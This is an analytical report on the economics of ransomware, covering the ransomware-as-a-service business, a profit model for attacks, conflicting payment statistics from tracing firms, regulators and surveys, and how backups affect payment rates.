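# What ransomware economics suggests about containing AI-enabled cybercrime

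## How ransomware earns money

Ransomware is a form of extortion in which criminals lock a victim's data, steal it, or both, and demand payment. They lock data by encrypting it, which makes it unreadable without a secret key, and then offer to sell the victim the key. Some groups now skip encryption and instead steal files and threaten to publish them, which is called data-theft extortion. Most victims are organisations such as companies, hospitals, schools and local councils.

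Young and Yung built a proof of concept for ransomware in 1996 (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, *On the Economics of Ransomware*, 2017), but the crime became a viable business only in 2013. That year the criminals behind CryptoLocker combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency. Early attacks hit single computers and demanded small fixed sums. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that traced about $16 million in ransoms to 19,750 likely victims, or some $850 each. From about 2018 groups attacked the networks of whole organisations, and the average payment reported by one negotiating firm rose from $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to $1.13 million in the second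 quarter of 2025.

Measures that cut a ransomware business's income or raise its costs can make an attack not worth attempting. Backups, insurance conditions, payment bans, sanctions, cryptocurrency tracing and takedowns (police or private operations that seize or disable criminal servers, software or accounts) could all do this. AI that makes attacks cheaper or lets more people mount them works against these measures. How far it undoes each one depends on which part of the business the measure affects.

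### From break-in to spendable cash

In 2023 three Americans who worked in cybersecurity extorted about $1.2 million in bitcoin from a single victim. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, the men were affiliates of a group called ALPHV BlackCat. Affiliates carry out attacks with a ransomware group's tools and keep most of the ransom. The core group wrote the software, ran the website for extorting victims, and took 20% of the ransoms. Criminals and police call this arrangement ransomware-as-a-service.

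An attack of this kind starts with access to a network. Affiliates can gain access themselves, by scanning the internet for unpatched devices or trying stolen passwords, or they can buy it from an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the access to others. Brokers buy stolen credentials in batches, test which ones open a corporate network, estimate the network's size, look up the company's revenue in commercial databases, and resell the promising credentials at a markup. The NCSC stresses that most victims are not chosen in advance, because criminals gather access on a large scale and filter it afterwards.

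Some brokers also take a share of the ransom. Aleksei Volkov, a Russian who sold access to the Yanluowang group and others, received a share when victims paid, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*. He charged up to $1,000 up front plus a percentage, and made more than $256,000 from two ransoms totalling about $1.5 million, according to ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. His partners therefore paid him more in ransom shares, roughly 17% of the total, than in up-front fees.

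Once inside, the affiliate moves from machine to machine, often with the same remote-administration tools the victim's IT staff use, and copies out files that look sensitive. If the plan includes encryption, the affiliate then deletes any backups within reach and encrypts the remaining files. The core group's web portal produces a copy of the software for each victim, with its own key, and hosts the chat page where the two sides talk. The affiliate doesn't need to write any code. According to *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022), *ransomware-as-a-service* removed the initial expense of developing effective ransomware and opened the trade to less skilled criminals.

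A small group can instead buy source code outright. The NCSC found Dharma, a well-known strain, on sale for as little as $2,000. The group behind Conti, by contrast, kept most of the work in-house and paid its attackers salaries plus commission.

The attacker may then negotiate, which takes time. Meurs and colleagues studied 481 attacks on organisations from 2019 to 2023, using Dutch police files and the records of an incident response firm (a company that helps victims investigate and recover). They argue that a rational attacker will set a low, fixed price when the likely ransom would not justify the effort of haggling, and negotiate only with victims who look able to pay more. Of the 481 victims, 119 (24.7%) paid. Victims who faced a high opening demand and then a discount paid more often than those who faced a low fixed price. Meurs and colleagues attribute this largely to filtering,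 because the victims who reach the bargaining stage are those with money and something to lose.

The same team read 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 groups. In conversations of ten messages or fewer, no victim got a discount or paid. In those of more than 100 messages, 86% of victims got a discount and about 45% paid. Victims who intend to pay have more reason to keep talking, so these figures don't establish that longer conversations lead to payment.

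Larger victims usually hire a professional negotiator, who works out what the attackers hold, bargains over the price and buys the cryptocurrency. One of the three ALPHV BlackCat affiliates, Angelo Martino, also worked as a negotiator. He pleaded guilty to selling the group his clients' insurance limits and bargaining positions. The US Department of Justice says this helped the group extract the largest possible ransoms.

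Payment is nearly always in bitcoin. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other financial firms. Bitcoin accounted for 97% of the ransomware payments in its *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025). The money generally goes first to an unhosted wallet, which the criminals control without a company administering it.

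The partners then divide the ransom. At 20%, the core group gets $240,000 of the $1.2 million, leaving $960,000 for the three affiliates, or $320,000 each if they share it equally. In *Showing the Receipts*, Cable, Gray and McCoy (2024) measured such splits by following ransoms through up to three onward transfers and looking for divisions at round percentages. Affiliates of LockBit and DarkSide typically kept over 80%. The observed share for NetWalker affiliates ranged from 50% to 95%, compared with the 80 to 90% given in public reports. Affiliates also tended to keep a larger fraction of larger ransoms. According to the NCSC, the core group accepts the smaller share because the affiliate does more of the work and rival groups compete for good affiliates. The NCSC's own estimate of the core group's cut was about 45% "until recently", and falling.

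The last step is cash-out, in which criminals turn the ransom into spendable money while trying to avoid being identified. Bitcoin transactions are public, so they try to make the money hard to trace. They split payments into smaller sums and pass them through several exchanges, some of them complicit, or use mixers, services that pool many people's coins and pay out different ones. Cable and colleagues found that only 42% of ransom addresses sent money to mixers. Launderers charge fees for either method, and police sometimes seize the funds before they can be cashed out.

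### Why groups threaten publication

Victims with working backups can restore their files without buying the decryption key, which limits what encryption alone can earn. Ransomware groups had long threatened to leak stolen files, but did not do so until November 2019, as the victim-support specialist Lawrence Abrams told KrebsOnSecurity (2019). That month the Maze group published 700 megabytes of data from the security company Allied Universal after it failed to pay. In December Maze opened a public website naming eight more companies that had refused to pay. Leak sites soon became standard among ransomware groups. Arete, an incident response firm, observed at the time that the sites made restoring from backups a much less attractive alternative to paying, and that Maze was reading the stolen files to decide how much to demand.

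The NCSC links the popularity of leak sites, where groups threaten to publish stolen data, to data-protection law, under which a company can face a large fine for losing personal data. Paying the ransom may not spare the company that fine, since it may be liable for the breach whether or not the data appears online. Some groups also learned to match the threat to the target. They encrypt the systems of manufacturers and logistics companies, which cannot work without them, but only steal data from law firms and healthcare providers, where confidentiality matters more.

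The evidence that publication threats raised the share of victims who pay is weaker than the incident responders' accounts suggest. In the Dutch data, attackers were more likely to open negotiations when they had stolen files, but Meurs and colleagues found no significant link between theft and eventual payment. Paying for deletion is also a poor purchase because victims can test a decryption key but cannot check that stolen data is gone. When police took over LockBit's servers in 2024, they found data that the group had promised paying victims it would destroy. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) uses that discovery to argue against paying for deletion. Coveware, which negotiates on victims' behalf, reports that only 15% of its clients who faced theft without encryption paid in the second quarter of 2026, a record low.

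### The profit equation

Economists and computer scientists have modelled this business since at least 2017. In the model of Laszka and colleagues the attacker earns the number of paying victims times the ransom, minus the cost of effort and a fixed cost of developing the software. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, from the same year, *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017), adds that each victim has a private maximum it would pay. Galinkin (2021), in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, reduced the matter to one attack: the probability of payment times the payment, minus the cost. Two additions, for money lost after payment and for the risk of punishment, bring in the work of police and financial regulators:

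expected profit per attempted attack = s × p × R × (1 − l) − c − F

Here s is the chance that the break-in succeeds, p is the payment rate (the share of extorted victims who pay), and R is the mean payment among those who pay. Laundering fees and seizures take a share l of the ransom. The cost of an attempt, c, covers access, tools, working time and part of any development cost. F is the expected loss from punishment, which is the chance that the attempt gets the attacker caught multiplied by how much the attacker would lose.

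R has to be a mean because a business depends on its total income, which is the number of payments times the mean payment. Suppose nine victims pay $100,000 each and a tenth pays $5 million. The attackers collect $5.9 million, which is ten times the mean of $590,000. The median, or middle payment, is $100,000, and multiplying it by ten gives only $1 million, less than a fifth of what they collected.

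Real payments are about this lopsided. For the second quarter of 2026, Coveware reported a mean of $1,880,612 and a median of $150,000. It attributed the gap to a handful of very large payments, many of them from law firms whose files a group called Silent Ransom had stolen. Cable and colleagues found a mean of $905,000 and a median of $254,000 across 1,013 payment addresses. FinCEN gives only medians for individual groups, "to reduce the effect of outliers", and puts ALPHV BlackCat's at $258,896. Dividing that group's total of $395.3 million by its 353 incidents gives a rough mean of $1.1 million. The reports include some attempted payments, so this figure is imprecise, but much of the income plainly comes from the outliers. The median is still useful for describing a typical paying victim. The mean is also volatile. Coveware's rose 176% in a single quarter, so one quarter's mean is weak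 evidence of a trend.

Suppose, for illustration, that s = 0.2, p = 0.15, l = 0.25, c = $2,000 and F = 0, and that there are two victims. One would pay $400,000 if it paid at all, and the other would pay $20,000. The expected income from the larger victim is 0.2 × 0.15 × $400,000 × 0.75, or $9,000.

| | Would pay $400,000 | Would pay $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected income per attempt | $9,000 | $450 |
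| Cost of the attempt | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected profit | $7,000 | −$1,550 |
| Break-even payment rate | about 3% | about 67% |

The last row gives the payment rate below which an attack costs the attacker more than it earns on average. Setting profit to zero and solving for p gives (c + F) ÷ (s × R × (1 − l)). Attacks on victims like the larger one would remain profitable until the payment rate fell from 15% to about 3%. If an attempt costs $2,000, attacks on victims like the smaller one lose money unless about two thirds of those victims pay. At a payment rate of 15%, attacks break even at a ransom of about $89,000.

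The payment rate in the base case matches Coveware's recent figure for data theft alone and is well below the 24.7% in the Dutch sample. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates 0.3 × $550,000, or about $165,000, for each technically successful attack, compared with $60,000 for the larger victim here, so the base case uses a conservative income figure. The success rate is the least reliable input. Galinkin used 54%, the share of attacks in a survey that ended with encrypted data, but companies can report only the attacks they notice.

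The cost is also poorly known. Galinkin arrived at $4,200 by adding $3,000 for malware, $400 for access and $800 for a loader, a small program that installs other malware. He included nothing for wages. His figure for access is close to recent prices. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives an average of $439, down from about $1,400 in 2023. At that price, most of the $2,000 in the base case is left for tools and labour. Galinkin assumed a higher cost and a higher success rate than the base case, and obtained break-even payment rates of 2.5% for a mean payment of $312,493 and 4.6% for a mean payment of $170,404. Two rather different sets of assumptions therefore put the break-even rate for well-off victims in the low single digits.

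The equation describes the criminal chain as a whole. An affiliate who gives the core group 20% of the ransom but bears the full cost of the attempt earns $5,200 of the $7,000 from the larger victim, and breaks even at a payment rate of about 4%. The core group collects the other $1,800 and pays almost nothing for each extra attempt, so it gains from recruiting affiliates even when some of them lose money.

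### Which term each lever moves

| Lever | Term | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | p, R | Victims can refuse, or hold out for a lower price |
| Insurance conditions | s, p | Insurers can require stronger access controls and tested backups |
| Payment bans | p | Covered victims may not pay |
| Sanctions | p, l | Paying a listed group becomes a legal risk; exchanges that serve it lose business |
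| Tracing and seizure | l, F | Laundering costs more, police recover funds and identify suspects |
| Takedowns | c, p, F | Groups must rebuild; police may obtain decryption keys or make arrests |

Mandatory reporting of attacks and payments provides data for estimating p and R and gives investigators payment addresses to trace, but it doesn't directly change any of the terms.

The first four terms are multiplied together, so halving any one of s, p, R or (1 − l) halves expected income. For the larger victim, that reduces expected profit by $4,500 per attempt, while doubling the cost of an attempt reduces it by $2,000. Measures that cut income can therefore reduce profit more than measures that raise costs when the targets are rich. Near the break-even point of $89,000, a few hundred dollars of extra cost is enough to turn a profit into a loss.

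F, the expected cost of punishment per attempt, is zero in the base case because many of the leading criminals live where Western police cannot arrest them. But it is not zero for everyone. Volkov received 81 months in prison, and two of the American affiliates received four years each. If one attempt in a thousand led to a punishment that the attacker would pay $1 million to avoid, F would be $1,000, adding 50% to the $2,000 cost.

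Galinkin thought p was the most promising term for defenders to target because attackers do not control it, and he recommended off-site backups above all. His model left out arrests, seizures and sanctions, so it could not compare them with backups. The terms can also change at the same time. In the second quarter of 2026, Coveware's overall payment rate fell to a record low while its mean payment nearly tripled. Judging an intervention by the payment rate alone would have missed the increase in payment size.

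### Short of labour or short of victims

Profit per attempt does not settle how many attempts there will be. That depends on what the attacker runs out of first.

Some attackers don't have enough skilled working time to attack every profitable network on their list, so they pick the best. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research bases his account of online crime on a similar constraint. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), he argues that attackers "must make profit in expectation" and need either costs that scale or an efficient way of finding viable targets. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attacks requiring effort on each victim reach far fewer people than automated ones, and are profitable only if those victims are worth much more than average.

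Other attackers run out of victims who will pay enough before they run out of time. In the base case, such a group would try to breach every network above the $89,000 threshold and then stop.

The same measure affects a group short of time differently from a group short of victims. Suppose a crew has time for ten attempts a month and a list of 200 suitable networks. If 50 of those networks install good backups, the crew attacks others and loses little. If a takedown forces it to spend a month rebuilding, it loses ten attempts. For a group short of victims, halving the payment rate raises the dividing line to about $178,000 and removes every network between the old line and the new one from its list, whereas a lost month may only postpone attacks it would have made anyway.

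Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a market split between cheap, high-volume attacks on mid-sized companies, with lower demands but an above-average payment rate, and expensive, targeted intrusions into large ones. Silent Ransom's methods are closer to the second kind in the labor they require. Its members phone employees while posing as IT support, and have walked into law offices to copy files. The NCSC describes criminals gathering access in bulk and sifting through it afterwards, which also suggests that, at least in 2023, they had more ways in than time to use them. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that criminals rely on generic methods such as ransomware, and seldom target software with only a handful of users, because of the cost of human effort.

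An attacker with more targets than it has time to attack can also run out of profitable ones if it automates its work. Automation can let it attack more networks each month, moving down its list from victims worth $400,000 to those worth $89,000, until attacking any of the remaining networks would not earn back the cost.

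## What the payment data show

No published series counts every ransom, because many victims keep their payments quiet and each series covers a different part of the ransomware business. Two series based on different evidence show that ransom payments fell by between a quarter and a third from 2023 to 2024. Payments were then roughly flat in 2025, while the number of victims that criminals claimed to have attacked rose by about half. The payment rate, p in the profit equation, has fallen in most recent series, but its estimated level depends heavily on the source.

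### How each series is made

The best-known totals come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. It collects wallet addresses from sources such as ransom notes and dark-web posts, according to the security training organisation SANS, and adds up what those wallets received. MEXC's *On-chain Ransomware Payments Declined to $820 Million in 2025* gives the Chainalysis total for 2023 as $1.23 billion, the highest on record. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) gives $892 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025. The method misses payments to wallets not yet linked to ransomware, so the totals tend to grow as investigators identify more of them.

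TRM Labs, a rival tracing company, reached a similar figure. Its *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* puts ransom payments at about $850 million in 2025, level with 2024. TRM Labs also publishes a wider total of all money reaching ransomware wallets, including transfers between criminal groups. That total fell from $1.9 billion to $1.3 billion, so treating it as ransom income would wrongly suggest that payments dropped steeply.

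FinCEN analysts searched financial firms' suspicious-activity reports for mentions of ransomware, removed duplicates and false positives, and sorted cases by the date of the attack. They found 1,512 incidents and about $1.1 billion in payments in 2023, then 1,476 and $734 million in 2024. The totals can be too high because they include attempted payments and sometimes legal transactions described in the same filing. The 2024 figure can also be too low because the analysts stopped collecting reports on 1 February 2025 and missed any late-2024 attacks reported after that.

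Only 176 of FinCEN's 7,395 reports concerned a victim who did not pay, so its incident count is close to a count of paying victims. That count fell by 2% in 2024, while the total paid fell by a third. The mean per incident dropped from roughly $728,000 to $497,000, but the median fell by only 11%, from $175,000 to $155,257. Most of the decline therefore came from the largest payments becoming fewer or smaller. R in the profit equation fell, but FinCEN's data cannot show whether p fell too, because banks seldom hear from victims who refuse to pay.

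*Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (Coveware by Veeam, 2026) reports a payment rate of 19% among Coveware's clients in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, but warns that these clients are not a representative sample of the market. They hired a firm whose standing advice is to plan on not paying, and whose owner, Veeam, sells backup software.

The security company Sophos commissions an annual ransomware survey. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) draws on interviews with 2,158 IT and security managers in 17 countries, all from organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees that had suffered an attack in the previous 12 months. Of the 1,214 whose data the attackers had encrypted, 48% paid the ransom and recovered data.

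| Series | What it measures | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Payments to known wallets, worldwide | $1.23bn | $892m | $820m (first estimate) |
| TRM Labs | Payments to known wallets, worldwide | | about $850m | about $850m |
| FinCEN | Payments in US financial firms' reports | $1.1bn | $734m | |
| Coveware by Veeam | Share of clients who paid, by quarter | | 25–36% | 20–27% |
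| Sophos | Share of firms with encrypted data who paid | 56% | 49% | 48% |

The Sophos figures come from surveys published the following year, so they match the calendar years only roughly.

These sources are hard to reconcile on how much victims pay. Among the 530 organisations that told Sophos what they had paid, 18% reported $5 million or more and another 30% reported between $1 million and $5 million. Even if every payment was at the bottom of its band, the payments would total about $670 million, more than four fifths of what Chainalysis found for the whole world in 2025. A survey of this size is very unlikely to have caught most of the world's ransom money, so either respondents overstate what they paid, or tracing misses a great deal, or both. It is safer to track changes over time within one series than to compare amounts between series.

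### Did payments fall in 2025?

Chainalysis reported that ransomware payments fell 8%, from $892 million in 2024 to $820 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is a first estimate, whereas the 2024 figure includes a year of revisions. The company first put 2024 at $813 million and raised that by nearly 10% over the following year as it identified more wallets.

The first estimate for 2025 was $820 million, about 1% above the first estimate for 2024, $813 million. If the 2025 figure is revised upward in the same proportion as the 2024 figure was, it will reach $900 million, also about 1% above 2024. Chainalysis expects the total to approach or exceed $900 million, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* points out that this would turn the fall into a small increase. TRM Labs also found no change, so payments in 2025 are better described as flat than down.

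The earlier fall is much more certain. To erase it, Chainalysis would have to find another $340 million in 2024 payments, more than four times what it added in the first year of revisions. FinCEN's separate evidence points to a decline of similar size.

There are no comparable revenue figures yet for 2026. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists an 8% fall in ransomware revenue and a 28% payment rate next to its victim count for January to June, but both figures are Chainalysis's results for 2025.

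### Why payment rates range from 15% to 48%

The payment rates of 15% from Coveware for data theft alone, 28% from Chainalysis and 48% from Sophos could all come from one set of attacks. Suppose criminals encrypt or steal data from 1,000 organisations. Of these, 400 have their data encrypted, and 192 of them (48%) pay. The other 600 face only a threat to publish stolen files, and 90 of them (15%) pay. In total, 282 of the 1,000 (28%) pay.

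| Group in the denominator | Payers | Group size | Payment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims with encrypted data | 192 | 400 | 48% |
| Victims of data theft alone | 90 | 600 | 15% |
| All extorted victims | 282 | 1,000 | 28% |
| All organisations attacked | 282 | 1,400 | 20% |

The Sophos survey shows the same effect in real data. Of the organisations whose data was encrypted, 48% paid. Those roughly 580 organisations were only 27% of the 2,158 surveyed.

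Different denominators explain only part of the gap between the Coveware and Sophos payment rates. Attackers encrypted data or disrupted services in 42% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware's overall payment rate was 19%, so if 15% of its other clients paid, about 25% of the clients in those cases did. That is half the Sophos rate for what should be a similar group. Coveware's advice to its clients may account for some of the remaining gap, and so may the way survey respondents recall or describe an attack.

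Other estimates of the payment rate vary just as widely. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports a Proofpoint survey in which 54% of victims worldwide paid. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches puts the rate at 31%, according to *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026). The rate among clients of the security company GuidePoint fell from 50% to 21% in a year, but *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) notes that the company had only 29 cases in the later quarter. About six of those clients paid, compared with nine of 18 a year earlier.

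Coveware's quarterly payment rates are also based on few cases. The percentages it gives for industries and company sizes in the second quarter of 2026, such as 17.2%, 14.1% and 9.1%, all fit a caseload of 99. If that is right, 19 clients paid, and four more would have brought the rate back to the previous quarter's 23%. With so few cases, chance alone could move the rate by about eight percentage points in either direction. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports a slight rise in the payment rate in the third quarter, with nearly 80% of incidents ending without payment, and treats the rise as ordinary variation.

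Averages over longer periods are more informative. The mean of Coveware's quarterly payment rates was 30% in 2024, 24% in 2025 and 21% in the first half of 2026. The rate had already fallen from around 85% in 2019, according to Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*.

Sophos's surveys showed the opposite trend until about 2024. The share of organisations that paid to recover encrypted data rose from 26% in the 2020 survey to 56% in the 2024 survey, and has since fallen to 48%. The surveys therefore don't support reading Coveware's record as a steady, general fall in willingness to pay since 2019.

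The steepest drop, in the share of victims who pay, needs the most caution. Computing lists Chainalysis payment rates of 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023, 63.8% for 2024 and 28.8% for 2025. Chainalysis does not define the group of victims behind its rate, but it links the 2025 low to the surge in victims claimed on leak sites. If those claims are in the denominator, the rate has a serious flaw, because many victims who pay never stay on a leak site long enough to be counted. The numerator would also be incomplete for 2025, for the same reason as the revenue total.

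### What leak sites count

Leak sites are the main source for the claim that attacks are rising. Chainalysis cites a 50% increase in claimed victims in 2025, using data from the tracking service eCrime.ch, and TRM Labs found a 44% increase. But groups often remove the names of victims who pay, as Hinton notes, so the sites over-represent victims who don't.

This bias can make the number of listed victims grow even when the number of attacks stays the same. Suppose groups attack 1,000 organisations a year and list only those that refuse to pay. If half pay in the first year and a quarter pay in the second, the number of names on the sites rises from 500 to 750, an increase of 50%. Dividing payments by listed names would exaggerate the fall in the payment rate. That ratio would fall by two thirds, from 100% to 33%, while the true payment rate would halve, from 50% to 25%.

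Some of the names are also false or old. Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims in 2025 or copied them from other groups' sites. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* that a group called DeadLock posted most of its victims in July 2026 in one batch, apparently of older cases. New groups have a reason to pad their lists, since a long list makes their threats look credible, and 42 groups made their first known claims in that quarter.

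Trackers also disagree about the number of victims. For the third quarter of 2026, Check Point counted 2,830 and GuidePoint 2,760, while Coker's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) gives Comparitech's count as 2,627. All three trackers called the quarter a record. The gap was far wider for the first half of the year, when Flashpoint counted 6,256 victims, a rise of 32%, and Bitdefender counted 4,641, up only 6% on the same months of 2025, according to inside-it.ch's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). Attacks have probably increased, since several trackers' counts have kept rising, but leak sites can't establish by how much.

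### Typical payments and total income

Published median ransom payments vary even more than payment rates. Chainalysis gives $12,738 for 2024, while FinCEN's median for the same year is twelve times as large. Much of the difference may arise because small payments from small businesses can appear on the blockchain without any bank filing a report. Sophos, which surveys only organisations with at least 100 employees, gives a median of $769,000.

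Chainalysis's median payment then rose by 368% in 2025, to $59,556, while total payments stayed about flat. The median can rise without any victim paying more if some of those who would have made small payments refuse to pay. Suppose three victims pay $10,000 each, one pays $100,000 and one pays $1 million. The median is $10,000 and the total is $1.13 million. If two of the small payers refuse the next year and the others pay the same, the median rises to $100,000 and the total falls to $1.11 million.

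TRM Labs found signs of the reverse shift. The number of ransomware strains that received payments of $10,000 to $100,000 rose from 24 to 38 in 2025, and activity between $250,000 and $500,000 declined. But the increase is in the number of strains, many of them new, and a strain that collects one small ransom counts as much as one that collects hundreds.

Coveware's mean and median ransom payments moved in opposite directions in the second and third quarters of 2026. In the second quarter, the mean nearly tripled while the median halved. In the third, the mean fell by 45% to $1,025,278 while the median rose by 167% to $400,000. Multiplying the payment rate by the mean gives the expected income from each extorted client, p × R in the profit equation. This was about $157,000 in the first quarter, $357,000 in the second and a little over $205,000 in the third. The second quarter therefore had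 the highest expected income per client of the three despite a record-low payment rate, although with around 20 payments a quarter, a single law firm could have accounted for much of the difference.

### Revenue, profit and harm

Ransom totals measure revenue. Profit also depends on costs, for which no comparable series exists. Chainalysis traced at least $14 million to initial access brokers in 2025, equal to less than 2% of ransom payments, but it does not know how much of that came from ransomware groups, and it has no figure for wages, software or failed attempts. If attacks rose by half while revenue stayed flat, revenue per attack fell by a third. But the price of access fell over the same period, and the rise in attacks is uncertain, so profit per attempt could have risen or fallen.

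Earnings vary widely between groups, so flat total revenue doesn't mean that every group is struggling. TRM Labs estimates that Akira alone took about $150 million in 2025, more than a sixth of the firm's estimated total for all groups, while most of the newer strains earned very little.

Ransomware causes more harm than its revenue reflects, and the two can rise or fall independently because attackers don't profit from losses such as halted production. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and caused an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) of economic damage, around three times the payments Chainalysis traced to all ransomware groups worldwide that year.

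Sophos found a mean recovery cost of $1.7 million per organisation, excluding any ransom, for downtime, staff time, equipment and lost business. This mean was 11% higher than in the previous survey, while the median ransom fell by 23%. The total for the 2,158 organisations is about $3.7 billion. Managers estimated these costs, so they have the same weakness as the survey's ransom figures, but victims who refuse to pay clearly still face a large bill. A measure that cuts p could therefore leave harm unchanged for some time, or increase it if refusing to pay means a longer shutdown. It would reduce harm only once groups responded by attacking less.

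### What it would take to credit a lever

A fall in payments after a new policy is weak evidence that the policy caused it. To show causation, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the policy, usually by looking at a similar group it did not affect. To test a ban on ransom payments by local councils, for example, they would compare councils under the ban with similar councils elsewhere, before and after it began. They would need records of every attack, including those where the victim refused to pay, collected in the same way throughout. They would also have to check whether criminals had moved to other victims. None of the series above was designed for this. They combine countries and types of victim, and the more detailed ones cover a single company's clients.

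Several causes probably contributed to the fall since 2023. Police disrupted ALPHV BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit two months later, just before FinCEN's totals dropped, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the takedowns caused the drop. Google Cloud also cites conflict among the criminals, better security, and victims' greater ability to recover. Chainalysis adds regulatory scrutiny, pressure on money launderers, and the break-up of large groups into small ones, some with software so poor that victims can decrypt their files for free. Smaller groups may also pick smaller targets, which would lower R even if victims were as willing to pay as before.

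The mix of attacks has also changed. The share of Coveware's cases involving encryption or disruption fell from 58% to 42% between the first and second quarters of 2026. If clients in those cases pay about 25% of the time and the rest pay 15% of the time, that shift would account for about 1.6 of the four percentage points by which the overall payment rate fell, even if no client became more reluctant to pay.

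Mass data-theft campaigns have a similar effect. In these campaigns, a group exploits one flaw in widely used software to steal files from many organisations at once. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the Cl0p group's first such campaign, in 2021. In its 2026 campaign against users of the product-design software Windchill, Cl0p had named about 71 victims by late September, and GuidePoint had confirmed no payments. Hinton reports GuidePoint's explanation that most of the stolen files were engineering files, which create less regulatory pressure than customers' personal data. Such a campaign adds dozens of refusals to the statistics but is weak evidence of how a hospital with encrypted records would respond.

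The choice of starting year also matters. Payments in FinCEN's data rose by 77% in 2023, so some of the fall in 2024 may be a return from an exceptional peak. In the same data, payments and incidents both fell in 2022 after a record 2021, but reached new highs within a year.

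## Backups and insurance conditions

Backups lower the payment rate, p, by giving victims another way to recover. They can also change the risk to other organisations, because attackers target those they expect to earn the most from. Laszka and colleagues built their 2017 model to study both effects.

### How one firm's backups affect others

In the model, organisations choose how much effort to put into backups. Meanwhile a single attacker chooses a ransom and decides how much effort to spend on each of two groups, such as hospitals and universities. An organisation that suffers a break-in then pays only if the ransom is no larger than the loss it would suffer by refusing:

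highest ransom worth paying = permanent loss from the attack ÷ backup effort

Backup effort here mainly means how often the organisation makes copies. Suppose lost work costs a firm $30,000 a day. With weekly backups, an attack destroys three and a half days of work on average, and the firm would pay up to $105,000 to get it back. With daily backups, it would pay at most $15,000. In the base case of the profit equation, an attack breaks even at a ransom of about $89,000, so daily backups would make this firm unprofitable to attack. The model assumes that business interruption costs the same whether the victim pays or refuses. If restoring from backups takes longer than using a key, the firm would pay more than the formula implies.

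Firms in the model buy too few backups. A firm that expects to pay any ransom gains nothing from extra copies during an attack, so it buys only enough to cover accidents such as disk failures. A firm that expects to refuse makes more effort:

backup effort = √(β × (accidental loss + chance of attack × attack loss) ÷ unit cost of backups)

β is the weight the firm gives to future losses, and is lower for firms that procrastinate. If the two losses are equal and an attack has a one-in-two chance of succeeding, the firm that would refuse makes only 22% more effort than the firm that would pay.

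Each firm ignores how its backups help protect others. If most organisations back up well, ransoms no longer cover the attacker's costs and the attacker gives up. But one firm's backups barely affect the attacker's decision, and that firm bears their whole cost. In Laszka and colleagues' numerical examples, organisations backed up enough to deter the attacker without coordinating when backups were very cheap. At somewhat higher prices, they would have done better if all had kept up their backups, but each cut back and the attacks began. This happened even when organisations gave heavy weight to future losses, so procrastination alone does not explain underinvestment. When attacks were cheap, no realistic amount of backup effort deterred the attacker.

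In the model, when potential losses rose in one group of organisations, the attacker concentrated on that group and the other group fared better. Backups reduce those losses, so a sector that improves its backups can expect some attacks to shift to sectors that have not. The numbers in these examples are illustrative, and the model cannot be used to estimate how many organisations would need good backups before real attackers gave up.

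### Backups in the Dutch cases

The most detailed evidence on backups comes from the 481 attacks in the Dutch police and response-firm records. *Ransomware Economics*, a 2023 paper by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues on the same pool of attacks, compares payments by the state of the victim's backups.

| Backups | Victims | Share who paid | Mean ransom among payers | Ransom income per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
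| None | 104 | 27% | €51,000 | €14,000 |
| Present but unusable | 78 | 58% | €361,000 | €208,000 |
| Partly recoverable | 87 | 28% | €488,000 | €135,000 |
| Fully recoverable | 122 | 11% | €1,513,000 | €161,000 |

Victims whose backups failed paid the ransom twice as often as victims who had none, probably because organisations with valuable data are more likely to keep backups. Comparing working backups with failed ones is therefore fairer than comparing them with no backups. Among victims with working backups, 11% paid, against 58% of those whose backups failed. Some of that gap may still reflect the attackers, since a crew skilled enough to destroy backups may also be better at extortion.

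The last column is p × R. Attackers received more than ten times as much per victim from those with fully recoverable backups as from those with none, because the 13 who paid gave about €1.5 million on average. After adjusting for revenue, data theft, insurance and other factors, the 2023 paper found no link between backups and ransom size. Backups therefore appear to lower p without changing R, and a few payments from rich victims can keep attackers' income high.

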